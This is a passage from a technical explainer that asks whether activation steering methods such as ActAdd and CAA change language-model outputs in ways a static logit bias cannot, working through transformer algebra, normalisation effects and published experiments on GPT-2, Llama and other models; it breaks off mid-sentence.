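# Does activation steering do more than a static logit bias?

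## Activation addition, logit bias and the question between them

Activation steering changes what a language model writes by adding a vector to its internal activations, the lists of numbers it computes between input and output. The model's weights don't change, and the edit lasts only while it is applied. *Steering Language Models with Activation Engineering* (Turner, Thiergart and colleagues, 2023) introduced one of the simplest versions, Activation Addition (ActAdd). In one demonstration, the unsteered model continued "I hate you because" with "you are the most disgusting thing I have ever seen". With a vector made from the words "Love" and "Hate" added, it continued with "you are so beautiful and I want to be with you forever".

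A logit bias is a cruder way to get kinder text. Before a language model produces a word, it gives every candidate a score, and anyone with access to those scores can raise or lower them by fixed amounts, for example raising "beautiful" a bit and lowering "disgusting" a bit. It is hard to tell from the steered text alone whether activation steering does more than this. There is also no settled theory that would decide the question. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) describes it as unclear precisely why methods like activation steering work.

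### From text to a prediction

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The tokenizer of GPT-2, the model family in which Turner and colleagues developed ActAdd, usually attaches the preceding space to a word, so " weddings" with its leading space is one token while "Weddings" splits into "W", "edd" and "ings". The vocabulary holds about 50,000 tokens. At each position in the text the model outputs one raw score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary, and a function named softmax turns the logits $z$ into probabilities for the next token:

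$$p_t = \frac{e^{z_t}}{\sum_u e^{z_u}}$$

Adding the same number to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so only the differences between logits matter. The software picks a token according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again.

A transformer, the architecture of nearly all current language models, does the computation in between. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it in the way that most work on steering relies on. An embedding table first assigns each token a vector (1,600 numbers long in GPT-2-XL), which starts the residual stream at that token's position. Each layer (GPT-2-XL has 48) reads from the stream and adds its own result back in, so at any depth the stream is the sum of the original embedding and everything the layers have written so far. Anything added to the stream, whether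 by a layer or by an experimenter halfway up, stays there unless a later layer writes something that cancels it, which is why steering by addition is possible.

A layer has two parts, attention and an MLP (multilayer perceptron). Attention moves information between positions, using several heads in parallel. Each head computes a query, a key and a value from the stream at each position. The match between the current position's query and the keys at earlier positions determines how much each earlier position contributes, and the values are what the head copies. Elhage and colleagues stress that where a head reads from is separable from what it copies, so an added vector can interfere with either. The MLP works on one position at a time, passing the vector there through a nonlinear function and adding the result to the stream.

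After the last layer, the unembedding matrix $W_U$ turns the final residual-stream vector $x$ into logits, $z = W_U x$. Each token has its own row in this matrix, and the token's logit is the dot product of that row with $x$. (GPT-2 also rescales $x$ just beforehand, a normalisation step that Elhage and colleagues leave out of their simplified account.) If a vector that points along the row for " wedding" reaches the unembedding unchanged, it raises the logit of " wedding", whatever the text is about. Elhage and colleagues use "direct path" for the route by which a token's embedding reaches the unembedding without passing through any layer. In steering, the direct path of an added vector is likewise the route by which it reaches the unembedding unchanged by later attention and MLP layers. Every other route is an indirect path.

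### ActAdd, step by step

The running example of Turner and colleagues is a vector meant to make GPT-2-XL talk about weddings. The recipe is short:

1. Choose two prompts that differ in the property of interest, here " weddings" and a single space.
2. Pad the shorter prompt with whitespace until both have the same number of tokens.
3. Run the model on each prompt and record the residual stream at the input to one chosen layer, here layer 16.
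4. Subtract the second recording from the first, position by position. The difference is the steering vector.
5. Multiply it by a coefficient that sets the strength, here 1.
6. Run the model on the user's prompt as far as layer 16, add the scaled difference at chosen positions, and let the remaining layers continue from there.

In symbols, with $\mathbf{h}^l_+$ and $\mathbf{h}^l_-$ for the two recordings at layer $l$ and $c$ for the coefficient, the edit at the chosen positions is

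$$\mathbf{h}^l \leftarrow \mathbf{h}^l + c\,(\mathbf{h}^l_+ - \mathbf{h}^l_-)$$

The method needs no training or gradients, only two extra forward passes. Adding "Love" without subtracting "Hate" worked poorly, presumably because a single word's activations contain a great deal besides its meaning, and subtracting those of a comparable prompt cancels much of this extra content. The user has to find a workable layer and coefficient by trial. Turner and colleagues usually searched layers 6 to 24 and coefficients 3 to 20.

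The choice of positions has large consequences. Turner and colleagues align the vector with the front of the user's prompt. GPT-2's input starts with a marker token, which is the same for both contrast prompts, so the difference there is zero. Since " weddings" is one token long, the wedding vector alters only the position that holds the first word of the user's prompt. In "I love dogs", that word is "I", but the model predicts the next word from the position of "dogs", which is not directly altered. The vector can affect that prediction only through attention, when later layers compute keys and values from the altered "I" and the position of "dogs" draws on them. Turner and colleagues illustrate this with made-up numbers, treating each stream as a single number and injecting at layer 6. Adding 36 takes the stream at "I" from 20 to 56, and the value at the top of the "dogs" column moves from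 12 to 15. They also tried additions further along the prompt, which steered more strongly, but altering the last position reliably broke the syntax of what followed.

### The averaged version

Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, changed both the source of the vector and the place where it goes in. Their method, CAA, starts from a set of multiple-choice questions with two answers, one of which shows some behaviour and one its opposite. A question on corrigibility, for instance, asks whether the model consents to a change that would make it use more slang. Each question yields two prompts, identical except that one ends in the letter of the matching answer and the other in the letter of the opposite answer. CAA takes the difference in activations at that letter and averages it over the whole set $\mathcal{D}$:

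$$v = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{D}|}\sum_{(p,\,c_p,\,c_n)\in\mathcal{D}} \big[\mathbf{a}_L(p, c_p) - \mathbf{a}_L(p, c_n)\big]$$

Here $\mathbf{a}_L$ is the activation at layer $L$, $p$ the question, and $c_p$ and $c_n$ the two answer letters. Panickssery and colleagues argue that hundreds of varied pairs give a less noisy vector than ActAdd's single pair. Averaging also matters for output bias, because the difference for any one pair includes the difference between the tokens "A" and "B". Averaging cancels this token difference only to the extent that the matching answer is "A" as often as "B".

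CAA then adds the same vector, times a multiplier, at every position after the user's prompt. ActAdd edits a position earlier than the one that makes the prediction, whereas CAA adds the vector to the residual stream at the predicting position itself. The vector can therefore affect the logits directly through the unembedding for every generated token after the first. Because of this difference, a finding about one method does not automatically carry over to the other, even though *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) reasonably classes both as "constant activation steering". Both add a constant vector, but the resulting change in the logits may or may not be constant.

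### Static logit bias

A static logit bias is a list of numbers, one per token in the vocabulary, which someone adds to the logits in the same way in every context:

$$z'_t = z_t + b_t$$

A logit bias can adjust every token in the vocabulary, though most of its entries may be zero. A thorough wedding bias would raise "bride", "ceremony", "dress" and "married" along with "wedding", each by its own amount, and lower competing tokens. With some 50,000 adjustable numbers, a logit bias is a stronger alternative to steering than "boosting a few keywords" suggests.

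A static logit bias adds the same amount to a token's logit in every context, but the effect on the token's probability depends on the context. Suppose the bias on " wedding" is 2 and the bias on every other token is 0. The odds of " wedding" against the rest then rise by a factor of $e^2$, about 7.4, in every context. If the token had a probability of 10% after "I'm going to a", it now has 45%. If it had 0.01% in the middle of a sentence about container shipping, it now has 0.07%, and a reader wouldn't notice the change. A fixed bias therefore makes " wedding" noticeably more likely only where the word was already plausible, so steered text that fits its context is weak evidence that steering does more than a static bias.

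In freely generated text, a coherent story about a wedding also does not show that anything inside the model changed before the first wedding word appeared. Once a logit bias has produced the word "wedding", the unmodified model has that word in its input and will add the guests and the cake without further help from the bias.

### Three hypotheses

Let $\Delta_t(x)$ be the change that steering makes to the logit of token $t$ when the preceding text is $x$. We can measure it by running the model on $x$ with and without the steering vector. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) makes a similar measurement for the answer tokens of its test questions.

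On the fixed-bias hypothesis, $\Delta_t(x)$ does not depend on $x$, so a single list $b$ reproduces the steered model in every context, and the vector is a roundabout way of applying it. This hypothesis is worth taking seriously. Turner and colleagues compare their vectors to "virtual bias terms", and Elhage and colleagues remark that in attention-only transformers, bias terms mostly end up as biases on the logits. In the simplified model that *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) analyses, steering shifts the logits by the same vector in every context.

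Steering may instead push the output by an amount that varies with the context. Later layers would respond to the added vector by favouring wedding words, strongly where a noun for an event fits and hardly at all after "the square root of". No single list $b$ could reproduce this variation. But the vector would still only make certain words more likely, without changing anything the model uses in further computation.

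The most ambitious hypothesis is that steering changes intermediate computation that later layers and tokens then use. If the added vector leads the model to represent the friend in a story as a bride, the pronoun, the location and the next event should all follow from that, and the context should determine which of them appears. Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) test this idea in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* They train models to track the state of a small system through a series of moves, writing down the state after each one, and then alter the internal value of one written state without changing the visible text. If the model computes from that value, it should apply the next move to the altered state, and a different next move should give a correspondingly different result. The paper distinguishes a direct effect on the output from "downstream control",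 where later computation responds to the edit in some way, and reserves "computational state" for edits that pass this test. A context-dependent push that works through later layers would count only as downstream control.

The three probably mix. A CAA vector may raise some tokens' logits by the direct path while also disturbing the attention layers above it. We can write $\Delta_t(x) = b_t + r_t(x)$, where $b_t$ is the average shift over many contexts and $r_t(x)$ is the remainder, and ask how large the remainder is and whether it affects the behaviour in question. Steering can act through the indirect path and still leave little remainder. ActAdd at the front of a prompt has to act through attention, but if the heads added nearly the same wedding-related vector at every later position, the shift in the output would still be close to a fixed bias.

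Logits can refute the fixed-bias hypothesis, because it is false if $\Delta_t(x)$ varies from context to context by more than a constant shared by all tokens. They are much less help in deciding between a varying push and changed computation, because either could make $\Delta_t(x)$ vary. Distinguishing those two requires interventions inside the network, or tasks in which altering an intermediate value has consequences that a push toward certain words would not have. A close match between steering and a bias would not prove that they work the same way inside the network, since two interventions can produce the same answer by different computations, as Shih and colleagues point out. But it would remove the behavioural evidence that steering does more than a bias.

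### Why the answer matters

The comparison matters partly because ActAdd is harder to apply than a logit bias. ActAdd requires access to a model's activations at a chosen layer, which commercial interfaces generally don't provide, and a search for the layer and coefficient. A logit bias needs only the output scores and one addition per token. Researchers already use "logit-level interventions" to steer models, as in *Steering Language Models Before They Speak* (2026). If a fixed logit bias has the same effect as ActAdd, there is little reason to modify activations.

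The answer matters more when steering is used as evidence about how models work. Turner and colleagues take ActAdd's success as experimental support for the view that models represent features such as love and hate as directions in activation space, and that they use those directions. This success is good evidence for that view if later layers process the direction in a way that depends on its representing love. It is much weaker evidence if the vector merely aligns with the unembedding rows for affectionate words, because steering then only makes words like "beautiful" more likely, and a logit bias on those words would work as well.

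Claims that steering has repaired a model's reasoning are open to the same objection. In *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models*, Yuan and Vlachos (2026) examined a vector that seemed to stop models from missing contradictions and found that it was pushing them toward the answer label "contradiction". They see the same risk in safety work, because a vector that only makes refusal words more likely would leave the harmful capability in place.

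## When adding a vector equals adding a logit bias

There is one case in which the two interventions are exactly the same. Suppose we add a steering vector $v$, scaled by a strength $\alpha$, to the residual stream after the last layer, in a model with no normalisation step before the unembedding. Write $h$ for the final residual-stream vector and $W$ for the unembedding matrix. The steered logits are then

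$$W(h + \alpha v) = Wh + \alpha Wv$$

The term $Wh$ gives the unsteered model's logits. The term $\alpha Wv$ also has one number per token, and it is the same in every context because it does not depend on $h$. It is therefore a static logit bias, $b = \alpha Wv$, which anyone with access to the weights can compute without running the model on any text.

Adding a vector at the last layer always amounts to a logit bias, but most logit biases can't be produced this way, because in GPT-2-XL $v$ has 1,600 entries and a logit bias has about 50,000. For example, a logit bias can raise " wedding" alone, while a vector that raises " wedding" also raises every token whose unembedding row points in a similar direction.

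### How to recognise a static bias

A static bias multiplies the probability of each token $t$ by $e^{b_t}$, and the softmax then rescales all the probabilities so that they sum to 1. The rescaling differs from context to context, but it cancels when we compare two tokens. If $p$ is the original model and $p'$ the biased one, then for any tokens $s$ and $t$ and any preceding text $x$,

$$\log\frac{p'_s(x)}{p'_t(x)} - \log\frac{p_s(x)}{p_t(x)} = b_s - b_t$$

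The right-hand side does not contain $x$, so a static bias changes the log-odds between any two tokens by the same amount in every context. If steering acts like a static bias, a steered model should show the same constant change. Testing this requires teacher forcing, where the steered and unsteered models score the same fixed text. Otherwise, wedding words in the steered model's own output could affect its later predictions.

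Changes in probability are a poor substitute, because they also depend on how likely the token already was. A bias of +3 on a single token has these effects:

| Probability before | Probability after | Change in percentage points | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.2% | 0.2 | 3 |
| 1% | 17% | 16 | 3 |
| 30% | 90% | 60 | 3 |
| 99% | 99.95% | 1 | 3 |

All four rows come from the same fixed number, so unequal changes in probability prove nothing.

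In *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train a vector that improves Qwen2.5-Math-7B on mathematics problems when added to the output of the last layer. No layer comes after it, so apart from the final normalisation the vector can only act as a logit bias. When they multiplied the vector by the unembedding matrix, "To" had the largest value of any token. "To" also gained the most probability on 1,000 prompts, but mostly at the first generated token, even though the vector is the same at every step. Sinii and colleagues explain that the softmax makes the effect depend on the initial logits. "To" is presumably a plausible word at the start of a solution and an implausible one in most other places.

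The signature also works in reverse. If the log-odds of every pair of tokens shift by the same amount in every context, some static bias reproduces the steered model exactly. Cohen, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Frustratingly Simple Black-Box Adaptation of Language Models via Logit Bias*, prove a version of this for a different purpose. They want to improve a model's reasoning when they can only add one fixed list $\delta$ to its logits at every step. The ideal correction for a token $y$ depends on the text so far. It is $\log Z(x, y)$, where $Z$ is the average of an exponentiated reward over all the ways in which the model might continue after writing $y$. A fixed list achieves the ideal exactly when

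$$\log Z(x, y) = \delta(y) + c(x)$$

for every text $x$ that the model can reach, where $c(x)$ may vary with the text but is the same for all tokens. If we put the steering shift $\Delta_y(x)$ in place of $\log Z(x,y)$, this is the condition under which steering equals a static bias.

They also bound the loss in reward when the match is only approximate. Suppose the ideal correction, up to that shared constant, stays within a Euclidean distance $\varepsilon$ of the fixed list at every position, measured over the whole vocabulary. The guaranteed improvement in reward then falls by $R\varepsilon\sqrt{T/8}$, where $R$ is the range of the reward and $T$ is the number of generated tokens. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and 200 tokens, the reduction is half the reward range. This is a worst case, but it means that a bias that closely matches steering on each token could still produce a visible difference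 over a long text.

For questions with two possible answers, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* computes the difference $\mathrm{logit}(y^+) - \mathrm{logit}(y^-)$ with and without steering, where $y^+$ is the answer that matches the target behaviour and $y^-$ is the other answer. If $y^+$ is "A" in every question, a static bias changes this difference by the same amount each time. If $y^+$ is "A" in half the questions and "B" in the other half, a static bias that raises the difference in one half lowers it by the same amount in the other.

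### What the final normalisation changes

Real transformers normalise the residual stream just before the unembedding, and this breaks the exact equivalence even at the last layer. A common version, RMSNorm, divides the vector by its length and multiplies each entry by a learned constant:

$$\mathrm{LN}(h) = \sqrt{d}\,\frac{h}{\lVert h\rVert}\odot\gamma$$

Here $d$ is the number of entries, $\gamma$ the list of learned constants, and $\odot$ stands for multiplication entry by entry. Since $\sqrt{d}$ and $\gamma$ are fixed, we can absorb them into the unembedding and call the result $\tilde W$. The unsteered logits are then $z = \tilde W h/\lVert h\rVert$, and the steered ones are

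$$z' = \frac{\tilde W(h+\alpha v)}{\lVert h+\alpha v\rVert} = \frac{\lVert h\rVert}{\lVert h+\alpha v\rVert}\,z \;+\; \frac{\alpha}{\lVert h+\alpha v\rVert}\,\tilde W v$$

The normalisation has two effects. The original logits now carry a factor $\lVert h\rVert/\lVert h+\alpha v\rVert$, which is below 1 whenever the addition makes the stream longer. If $\alpha v$ is at right angles to $h$ and equally long, the sum is $\sqrt2$ times as long as $h$, and the original logits shrink to 0.71 of their size. A lead of 4 between the model's favourite token and the runner-up becomes a lead of 2.8, so the odds fall from about 55 to 1 to about 17 to 1 before the push toward wedding words even comes in. Steering of this kind makes the model less sure of everything it was going to write. (A vector that points partly against $h$ can shorten the stream, and then the original logits grow.)

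The size of the push also changes with the context, because its denominator contains $h$. Suppose $\alpha v$ is 100 units long and at right angles to $h$, which is 100 units long in one context and 200 in another. The push is then about 1.6 times as strong in the first context as in the second. The original logits shrink to 71% of their size in the first context and 89% in the second.

GPT-2 uses LayerNorm, which also subtracts the vector's mean and adds a learned constant. The algebra becomes longer, but the rescaling remains.

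The size of this effect depends on how long the added vector is relative to $h$. A vector at right angles to $h$ and one tenth as long leaves the original logits at 99.5% of their size, while one twice as long as $h$ leaves them at 45%. Strong steering at the last layer therefore differs from a static bias, while weak steering is close to one as long as $h$ has a similar length in most contexts.

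A steered model can thus fail the log-odds test even if no later layer responds to the vector. In that case, normalisation reduces a lead of 10 logits ten times as much as a lead of 1, and multiplies the vector's push on every token by the same number. The steered logits are therefore the original logits times one number plus a fixed list of token pushes times another, and both numbers vary by context. A static bias fitted to the steered model's outputs can match the average push but not the rescaling, so this kind of mismatch is weak evidence that steering does anything interesting.

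### Earlier layers: direct and indirect paths

Most steering happens in the middle of the network. In their appendix to *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau follow a vector from there to the output. If we add $\alpha v$ at layer $\ell$, the residual stream at the end is

$$h_{\text{final}} = h_\ell + \alpha v + R(\alpha)$$

where $R(\alpha)$ is the sum of everything that layer $\ell$ and the layers after it write into the stream while steering is on. These layers would have written something without steering too, namely $R(0)$. If we leave the final normalisation aside, the change in the logits is therefore

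$$\Delta(x) = \underbrace{\alpha Wv}_{\text{direct}} + \underbrace{W\big[R(\alpha) - R(0)\big]}_{\text{indirect}}$$

The direct part is the same static bias as in the last-layer case, no matter how early in the network the vector is added. The rest of the effect is the indirect part, which depends on $x$ because the later layers combine the vector with whatever else the stream contains. *Activation-Conditioned Self-Distillation* (2026) refers to this when it describes the effect of a fixed vector as dependent on the hidden state and on the computation that follows. The equation allows this dependence but does not determine its size, and the indirect part can also be nearly constant.

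An attention head's weights on the current and earlier positions sum to 1, so adding the same vector to the values at every position adds exactly that vector to their weighted sum. For example, a head with weights 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 picks up 0.7 of the vector from one position, 0.2 from another and 0.1 from the last. Sinii and colleagues prove that a vector added to every token's values passes through the head as a constant term, whatever the attention pattern. The proof leaves out the normalisation before attention and assumes the queries and keys are unchanged, so the attention weights stay the same.

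If only some positions carry the vector, the sum is no longer complete. Let $S$ be the set of steered positions and $A_{ti}$ the weight that position $t$ gives to position $i$. With the weights held fixed, the head adds to the stream at position $t$

$$\alpha\Big(\sum_{i\in S}A_{ti}\Big)W_O W_V\, v$$

where $W_V$ is the matrix that produces the head's values and $W_O$ the one that writes its result back into the stream. CAA steers the positions after the user's prompt but not the prompt itself, so the sum is the share of attention that goes to generated text. This share can grow as the answer gets longer, and the contribution of the head with it.

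When ActAdd adds its vector at the front of the prompt, $S$ contains only one or a few early positions. The direct term $\alpha Wv$ is missing at every later position, so the vector can affect the output there only through attention. The vector has a direct path to the output at the positions where it is added, but the model's output there predicts the next word of the prompt, which the user has already supplied. Turner and colleagues note that using only a subset of positions distinguishes ActAdd from inference-time intervention, a similar method that adds its vector at every position.

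The resulting push varies with the attention weights. If a head attends to the steered position with a weight of 0.2 from every later position, it adds $0.2\,\alpha\,W_O W_V v$ at each of them, and if the layers above pass this on unchanged, the logits shift by a constant vector. If the weight is 0.4 in one context and 0.05 in another, the push is eight times as strong in the first, but it favours the same tokens in the same proportions.

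Two other things can make the push differ in kind. First, the vector also changes the key at the steered position, so later positions may give that position more or less attention. Because attention weights sum to 1, the rest of the text then gets correspondingly less or more, and the effect of that depends on what the text is. Second, the MLPs above are nonlinear, so their response to the same addition depends on what else is in the stream. Only experiments can show whether these effects are large. Sinii and colleagues found that the shifts become more uniform again at the last layer for vectors they trained and added at every position, but this doesn't tell us much about a vector at the front of a prompt.

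### A model in which steering is a static bias

Taimeskhanov et al. study how the effect of steering depends on its strength. Most of their theory uses a model so simple that steering it is exactly the same as adding a static logit bias. The model's vocabulary is divided into separate concepts. In their example, the nine tokens are three lower-case letters, three capitals and three Greek letters. Every context contains tokens of only one concept, and each token is more likely after a context of its own concept than after a context of any other concept. The model gives each context $c$ a freely adjustable vector $h_c$ and computes the logits as $Wh_c$, with no attention, MLPs or normalisation. The steering vector is the average of $h_c$ over $q$ contexts that show the target concept, minus the average over $q$ contexts that don't.

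If the model has learned its data perfectly, steering with strength $\alpha$ turns the probability $p(z\mid c)$ of a token $z$ into

$$p_\alpha(z\mid c) = \frac{p(z\mid c)\,e^{\alpha M(z)}}{\sum_{z'}p(z'\mid c)\,e^{\alpha M(z')}}$$

Here $M(z)$ is the average log-probability of $z$ after the $q$ target contexts minus its average after the $q$ others. It is positive for tokens of the target concept and zero or negative for the rest. $M(z)$ does not depend on the current context, so this is a static bias with $b_z = \alpha M(z)$. Because the model assumes the fixed-bias hypothesis, it can't be evidence for that hypothesis. It is useful because it shows how much of the behavior seen in steered models a static bias alone would produce.

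The most surprising prediction is that most tokens, including most tokens of the target concept, first gain probability as the strength grows and then lose it. The reason lies in the rate of change:

$$\frac{d}{d\alpha}\,p_\alpha(z\mid c) = p_\alpha(z\mid c)\,\big(M(z) - \overline{M}(\alpha)\big)$$

$\overline{M}(\alpha)$ is the average of $M$ over all tokens, weighted by their steered probabilities. A token gains as long as its own $M$ is above this average. But steering moves probability toward tokens with high $M$, which raises the average, and sooner or later it overtakes every token except those with the highest $M$ of all. To see this with invented numbers, let " wedding" have $M = 3$ and a probability of 1%, let " bride" have $M = 2$ and 4%, and let everything else have $M = 0$:

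| Strength $\alpha$ | " wedding" | " bride" | Everything else |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 4% | 95% |
| 1 | 14% | 20% | 66% |
| 2 | 56% | 30% | 13% |
| 3 | 83% | 16% | 1% |
| 4 | 93% | 7% | under 0.1% |

The probability of " Bride" rises to about 30% and then falls to 7%. Its bias increases at every step, but " wedding" has a larger bias and takes up a growing share of the probability. A static bias is therefore enough to explain why strong steering can make a concept word rarer, without assuming a complicated reaction inside the network.

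The model also predicts that tokens outside the target concept peak at a lower strength than tokens inside it, and that the strength at which a given token peaks varies by context. It predicts that the total probability of the target concept rises along an S-shaped curve, and that the model's average loss on its training data grows with $\alpha^2$ for small strengths in either direction, so even weak steering makes it a slightly worse predictor overall.

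For actual transformers, the authors prove only what happens at very large strengths. Every layer normalises its input, so what it writes stays bounded however large $\alpha$ becomes. The term $\alpha v$ has no such limit and eventually outweighs everything else in the stream. The final normalisation then removes its length, and the logits approach

$$W\,\mathrm{LN}(v)$$

In this limit, the prompt has no influence on the next token. Only the direct path remains, so the output is the normalised steering vector multiplied by the unembedding. Experiments at extreme strengths will therefore make steering look as if it only changes the logits directly, even if later layers contribute a lot to its effect at moderate strengths.

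But very strong steering also differs from a static bias, because it makes the prediction the same in every context. To do that, it has to shift the log-odds by different amounts in different contexts, whereas a static bias shifts them equally and so preserves the differences between contexts.

The proof assumes a non-zero vector at every position. Because it treats each position separately, it also covers the generated positions that CAA steers. The proof does not apply to ActAdd, where the positions that predict new text receive no vector and keep their information about the prompt.

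Tests of the theory covered twelve concepts, among them joy, evil and mathematics, and eleven models. The models ranged from a one-layer GPT with 9 million parameters to Qwen 3 with 8 billion, and included GPT-2, Gemma 3 and Llama 2. Each test added the vector at every position of the prompt. The rise and fall of token probabilities appeared across models and concepts. The loss, measured on a million tokens of web text, was U-shaped around zero and levelled off at large steering strengths, as the transformer limit implies. At a strength of 200, the most likely next tokens under joy steering included "happiness" and "ecstatic".

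The predicted S-shaped curve held less well for whole concepts. A language model judged whether each steered text expressed the concept, and the paper describes the prediction as "more often true than false". One exception came from the judge, which counted words like "cold" and "sad" as evil when Gemma 3 1B was steered toward evil at moderate strengths. Stricter instructions for the judge removed much of this early bump in the curve. Vectors in early layers also fitted the theory less well, with fewer concept words among the tokens that became more likely or came to dominate.

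The matching curve shapes provide little evidence about whether the bias is static, because each probability curve follows a single prompt as the strength grows. The log-odds test would hold the strength fixed and compare prompts. The tokens that become most likely at high strength provide more direct evidence. In the simple model, these are the tokens with the largest $M$. In the real models, this was generally true when the vector was added at the final layer, but not at intermediate layers. The static-bias formula thus predicts the right tokens where the vector can act only through the direct path, but often predicts the wrong ones where later layers can process it. A different fixed list of biases might still fit at intermediate layers, but the contrast data alone don't give us that list.

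### A constant shift in belief instead

Steering could also add a constant to something other than a token's logit. In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues propose that steering changes a model's prior, which is how strongly it leans toward a concept, such as a psychopathic persona, before it sees any evidence in the prompt. Examples in the prompt then act as evidence, which changes the likelihood.

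The constant comes from the same algebra as in the last-layer case. Suppose the model represents the concept as a direction $d$, and a linear readout $w$ somewhere in the network measures how strongly the stream $h$ expresses it. Adding $m$ times $d$ to $h$ changes the readout from $w\cdot h$ to $w\cdot h + m\,(w\cdot d)$, and the added amount does not depend on $h$. If $w$ were a row of the unembedding, this amount would be a bias on one token. Here the readout is a belief about the persona, which the model can still combine with the question before it outputs a word.

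For $N$ examples in the prompt and steering strength $m$, the formula for the log-odds of the concept $c$ is

$$\log\frac{p(c\mid x)}{1-p(c\mid x)} = a\,m + b_0 + \gamma N^{1-\kappa}$$

$b_0$ is the model's initial leaning, and $a$ is the effect of one unit of steering. $\gamma$ and $\kappa$ describe how evidence builds up, with each further example counting a little less than the one before. (In the paper, $\kappa$ is called $\alpha$.) The formula assumes that the model gives the persona's answer with probability $p(c\mid x)$.

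Bigelow and colleagues tested this with CAA vectors on five personas, including narcissism and moral nihilism. They asked the model yes-or-no questions about whether it would say a given statement, using 1,000 statements per persona. Each question followed 0 to 128 examples answered in character. They ran Llama-3.1-8B on 100 random sequences for each number of examples, averaged the results, and fitted the four parameters for each persona. They left groups of neighbouring steering strengths out of the fit, then used the formula to predict the model's behaviour at those strengths. The predictions correlated with the model's actual behaviour at $r = 0.98$, as they did for Qwen-2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-70B. The correlation was 0.97 for Gemma-2-9B. It fell to 0.87 for traits that the model readily shows without steering, such as an interest in science.

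The formula also predicts how many examples a model needs before it gives the persona's answer more than half the time. Positive steering lowers that number, and for Llama-3.1-8B the predicted and observed crossing points correlated at $r = 0.97$. A high correlation is easier to get here than it may seem, because the rate of persona answers changes smoothly from nearly 0 to nearly 1 over the grid. Still, the formula has only four parameters, and it predicts behaviour well at steering strengths it was not fitted to.

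A static logit bias cannot reproduce this effect, because the persona's answer is "Yes" for half the statements and "No" for the other half. Suppose the persona's answer starts at a probability of 20% and steering raises its log-odds by 1.5, which brings it to 53% on both kinds of question. To do this, steering has to raise the log-odds of "Yes" over "No" by 1.5 on the first half and lower them by 1.5 on the second. A fixed bias of 1.5 toward "Yes" would also raise the persona's answer to 53% on the first half, but would lower it to 5% on the second.

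The published averages don't compare the two halves, but they are still evidence against a fixed preference for one answer. In the example, such a preference raises the average from 20% to 29%, so a higher average alone would be weak evidence against it. However, if all questions start from the same probability below 50%, no bias toward "Yes" or "No" can lift the average above 50%, because it lowers the probability on one half as it raises it on the other. Steering did lift the average above 50% when the prompt held slightly too few examples for the unsteered model to get there. Real questions start from different probabilities, so a fixed bias has a little room to lift the average past 50% when it is already close.

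The account fails at large steering strengths, where the average returned to 50% even after many examples. Bigelow and colleagues interpret this as behaviour falling to chance. But a model that answered "Yes" to everything would also score 50%, so strong steering may have acted as a token bias. Distinguishing these explanations would require separate figures for the "Yes" and "No" questions.

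## What the original ActAdd experiments tested

Turner and colleagues first described ActAdd in a 2023 blog post about GPT-2-XL and later expanded the post into a paper with larger datasets and newer models. Neither version compares ActAdd with a logit bias, but a fixed bias would have produced most of the results.

The measurements on existing text exclude predictions at the positions where the vector was added, so they capture only effects that went through attention. Those effects can still amount to a fixed bias.

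### Predicting existing text

Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a text. It is the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token, so a model that gave every token a probability of 5% would have a perplexity of 20. If the wedding vector works, it should lower perplexity on text about weddings and leave it unchanged on other text.

The first test used GPT-4 essays on trends in the wedding and shipping industries, split into sentences. With the " weddings" vector added at layer 16 with a coefficient of 1, GPT-2-XL's perplexity fell to 0.875 of its normal value on wedding sentences and to 0.994 on unrelated ones. Results for descriptions of Macedonia and a recipe for vegan banana bread were similar to those for shipping. Adding the vector before layer 9 raised perplexity on the shipping sentences.

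Turner and colleagues sampled 300,000 documents from OpenWebText, a public recreation of GPT-2's training data. Half of them contained at least one of nine words, including "marriage", "bride" and "honeymoon". The vector lowered perplexity more in documents where these words were more frequent. The reduction was about 4% where they made up 3% of the tokens, and perplexity was unchanged where they were absent.

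A bias on the same nine words would do well on this test, because the experimenters grouped the documents by how often those words occur. The unsteered model predicts each token from only the preceding text, so it tends to give these words too little probability in documents selected for containing them. Anything that raises their probability will help. In a separate measurement, described below, "wedding" and "weddings" each gained about 1 in log-probability. In a document where the nine words make up 3% of the tokens, an average gain of that size would by itself lower perplexity by 3%, which is most of the observed effect.

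A logit bias toward wedding words would also barely raise perplexity on unrelated text. Suppose wedding words together have a probability of 0.01% at a typical position in an essay on shipping, and we add 3 to their logits. Every other token then loses about 0.2% of its probability, and perplexity rises by about 0.2%. One reader of the paper's online announcement raised this possibility, asking whether wedding words might also become proportionally more likely on unrelated topics, by an amount too small to see on the graph.

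A bias on wedding words alone would make every other token less likely, so it does not explain why perplexity on the unrelated sentences fell slightly, to 0.994 of its unsteered value. This is clearer with a second vector, which was made from the word " worst" and tested on reviews of a Las Vegas buffet. Perplexity fell most on negative reviews, by about 4% at the best layers, but it also fell on neutral and positive ones. Raising only words like "awful" should have made the positive reviews harder to predict. A bias over the whole vocabulary could still produce both results, for example by favouring words that are common in GPT-4's essays or in restaurant reviews of any kind.

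A static logit bias explains one of ActAdd's side effects less well. ActAdd made the model worse at predicting sequences of null characters, which are invisible filler. Turner and colleagues could not explain the problem and removed these characters from the data. After a long run of one character, the next is nearly certain, and a moderate bias would barely change that prediction.

### Shifts in individual tokens

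The blog post also reports results for a single prompt, "I'm excited because I'm going to a". Adding the wedding vector made " wedding" more than ten times as likely, and it became the most likely next token. The probability of " br", the first piece of "bridal", rose by a similar factor, while the probabilities of "movie", "game" and "conference" fell. Almost all of the KL divergence (a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another) came from " wedding", which contributed 0.781. The second-largest contribution was 0.024, from " br".

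This looks like the signature of a bias on one or two words, but a single prompt can't test the fixed-bias hypothesis. Whatever steering does to one distribution, the list

$$b_t = \log p'_t - \log p_t$$
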